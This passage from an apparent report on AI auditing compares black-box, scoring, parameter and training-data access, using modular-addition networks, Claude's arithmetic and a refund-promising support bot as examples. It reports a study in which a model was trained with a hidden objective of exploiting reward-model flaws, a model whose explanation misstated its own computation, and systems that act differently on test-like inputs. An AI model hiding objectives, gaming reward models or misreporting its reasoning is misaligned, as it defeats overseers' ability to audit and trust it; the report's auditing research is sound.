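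Errors can also help distinguish the two methods. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every question wrong at certain differences between the two numbers. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. A system that failed mainly on numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle would be more likely to use the Pizza method. But the complete Pizza network combined several circles, each working where another was weak, so it made no errors for an outsider to analyse.

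### When researchers disagree about opened networks

Examining a network's internals provides more evidence, but researchers still have to interpret it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

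In McCracken and colleagues' account, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each group narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer is left where groups from several circles overlap. They found this pattern in both kinds of network and in designs with one to four layers. The number of different circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the size of the clock, as their theory predicts.

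Whether Clock and Pizza count as the same mechanism depends on what the investigator wants to know. The abstract description explains what the networks have in common, but it leaves out the factor that makes nearly opposite numbers difficult for the Pizza method. Someone looking for likely failures would need to know that factor.

McCracken and colleagues also describe two groups of researchers who disagreed about how networks had learned to combine permutations (rearrangements of a list), even though both groups could see all the parameters. The first group proposed that the networks represent each permutation as a linear operator and multiply the operators. A later group examined networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that they use a different method based on cosets, which are sets of related permutations.

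### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models can add differently from how they say they do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. The model used parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and another to work out that the last digit of 6 + 9 is 5, and combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

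*How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, an article in the newsletter ByteByteGo, says that Claude learned to do arithmetic and to explain it through completely separate processes. It says the explanations come from human-written text, and that the part of the model that writes them has no access to the strategies Claude uses to calculate. The mismatch between Claude's explanation and its calculation is good evidence that this particular explanation did not report the computation, but one mismatch can't establish that the processes are completely separate.

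Matton and colleagues measured which inputs affected an answer and checked whether the explanation mentioned them. In this result, the explanation mentions the right inputs, since both numbers affect the answer, and is wrong only about what the model did with them. No test that removes or replaces a number in the question would have revealed this error.

Other mechanisms would also give the right answer. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes an addition module that computes a sum's remainders for several divisors at once. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 when dividing by 2, 4 when dividing by 5, and 4 when dividing by 10. Someone who saw only the final answer couldn't distinguish this method from carrying or from Claude's parallel paths.

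Mistakes would be more informative. A system that uses the schoolbook method but sometimes forgets to carry will occasionally answer 85 instead of 95, and will make errors only in sums that require carrying. A system that combines the right last digit with a poor estimate of the sum's size might answer 85 or 105, and might also answer 69 or 89 for 42 + 37, which requires no carrying. An investigator who finds answers that are too high and too low in both kinds of sum can rule out forgotten carries as the only cause.

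This doesn't prove that the system uses parallel paths. A schoolbook method that sometimes omits a carry and sometimes adds an extra one could produce the same errors. Capable models also make few mistakes with two-digit numbers, so the investigator would need to test longer ones, which the model might handle by another method. Scoring access would help, because the investigator could compare the probabilities of 85 and 105 even when the model always answers 95.

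### The system around the model

Unlike a neural network trained on modular addition, which runs on its own, a support bot's model works alongside the hidden prompts, filters and other software described earlier. An outsider can mistake the effects of any of these for effects of the model.

Suppose the company's software uses model 2 to answer messages that mention an illness and model 1 to answer all others. The table shows how often each model promises a refund.

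| | Customer not insured | Customer insured |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (no illness mentioned) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 (illness mentioned) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The interaction comes entirely from the router, the software that chooses between the two models, and neither model uses the illness. But because the numbers are the same as in the refund table, an outsider would naturally infer that the model uses the illness together with the insurance.

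To test for a router like this, the investigator could have a healthy customer mention a relative's pneumonia. If the promise rate for insured customers rises to 0.90, the router may be reacting to the word. But a single model that had learned to associate medical words with refunds would produce the same result, so the test can't show which explanation is correct.

Other hidden parts can mislead an investigator in similar ways.

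| Part of the system | What happens | What the outsider may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | The company's instructions say to refund ill customers who have insurance | The model learned this rule in training |
| Filter | A filter replaces promises to uninsured customers with a standard refusal | The model refuses uninsured customers |
| Memory | A stored note says that the customer is insured, so deleting the insurance from the conversation changes nothing | The bot doesn't take insurance into account |

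Withheld reasoning causes a different problem. The illness can affect the reply directly or through the hidden reasoning, so its direct and total effects can differ, as they can for a customer's earlier message. Here, though, the investigator can't read the reasoning or hold it fixed. Changing the customer's message therefore measures only the total effect, and the investigator can't tell whether the reply depended on the reasoning.

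Developers who send requests directly to the model provider can bypass the company's prompt, router and memory, and so rule out some of these explanations. If the interaction between illness and insurance disappears when they remove the company's prompt, the prompt was necessary for it. If it persists, the prompt may still have reinforced something the model would do anyway. Developers can't remove the parts the provider adds, such as filters or further routing behind a model's name.

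An outsider can avoid most of these errors by limiting the conclusion to the system that replied. The claim "Mentioning an illness makes this support bot promise more often" is true whether the cause is a model, a router or a prompt. The claim "The model weighs the illness against the terms" goes further because it describes a part of the system that the outsider never observed on its own.

### What more access adds

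The levels of access defined at the start of this report provide different kinds of evidence. The last row of the table adds information that only the company can give an auditor.

| Access | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | How often each reply follows each input | Simple addition of the two facts can't explain the refund table |
| Scoring access | How likely other replies were | The distance between two numbers affects a Pizza network's scores |
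| Parameters | The internal computation, and what happens when a researcher alters it | Accuracy falls to 32.8% when one circle remains |
| Training data and company records | What the developer trained the model on, and which software surrounds it | A written rule for routing messages about illness |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Auditors who also have its parameters can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, study the internal computation and see how the model changes with further training. Documents and data from the company help them decide what to test. These are good reasons to expect better audits, but the paper relies on arguments and earlier research and does not compare auditors who examined the same system with different levels of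 access.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that rate a model's replies during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the parameters and the training data found it. The fourth team could only send messages and read replies, and it failed.

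This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence that access to the parameters made the difference. The fourth team also lacked the training data, which the others could search for clues. The teams had different members and used different methods, and only one had restricted access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this team. A better comparison would randomly assign several teams to each level of access and give one group the training data but not the parameters.

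Internal evidence can also answer questions that no audit of replies can settle. Anthropic argues that understanding a model's mechanisms lets people check whether it is aligned with human values. In the addition example, examining the model's internals showed that its explanation was wrong. But the dispute about permutations shows that researchers can misread a mechanism even in a small network, and commercial language models are far larger.

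### When behaviour is enough

Many questions about a chatbot concern only what it does. A travel company may want to know how often its bot promises refunds that the booking terms don't allow. A regulator may want to know whether customers with different names get different answers. In both cases, the replies cause the harm, and the company would have to correct them whatever mechanism produced them.

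*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. This access provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. Auditors can also repeat queries as often as they need and test a system in advance rather than waiting for complaints.

The paper also goes too far in saying that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. The results describe the version, settings and inputs that the auditor used, and customers may use others. A system may also respond differently to inputs that look like tests. The claim holds best when auditors query the deployed product that customers use, with messages sampled from real conversations.

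Querying the deployed product also has an advantage over studying the model's parameters, which contain no trace of the router, the filter or the company's prompt. An auditor who studied only model 2 from the routing example would find that it promises refunds to most insured customers, whether or not they mention an illness. That is true of model 2, but a customer using the support bot would get a promise far less often without mentioning an illness. Auditors who have the parameters therefore still need to test the complete system.

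Behavioural evidence can put a limit on how often something happens, but it can't show that it never does. If none of 3,000 randomly sampled conversations contains an improper promise, the true rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A bot that handles a million similar conversations a year could still make improper promises in up to about 1,000 of them. The limit applies only to conversations like those in the sample.

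Knowing the mechanism is most useful for inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose the travel company uses the version of Program 1 that gives a point for every mention of an illness. An auditor who had tested only the eight combinations in the refund table would have no particular reason to mention the illness twice. A developer who could read the program would notice that a second mention earns a second point, and that an uninsured customer can get a refund promise this way.
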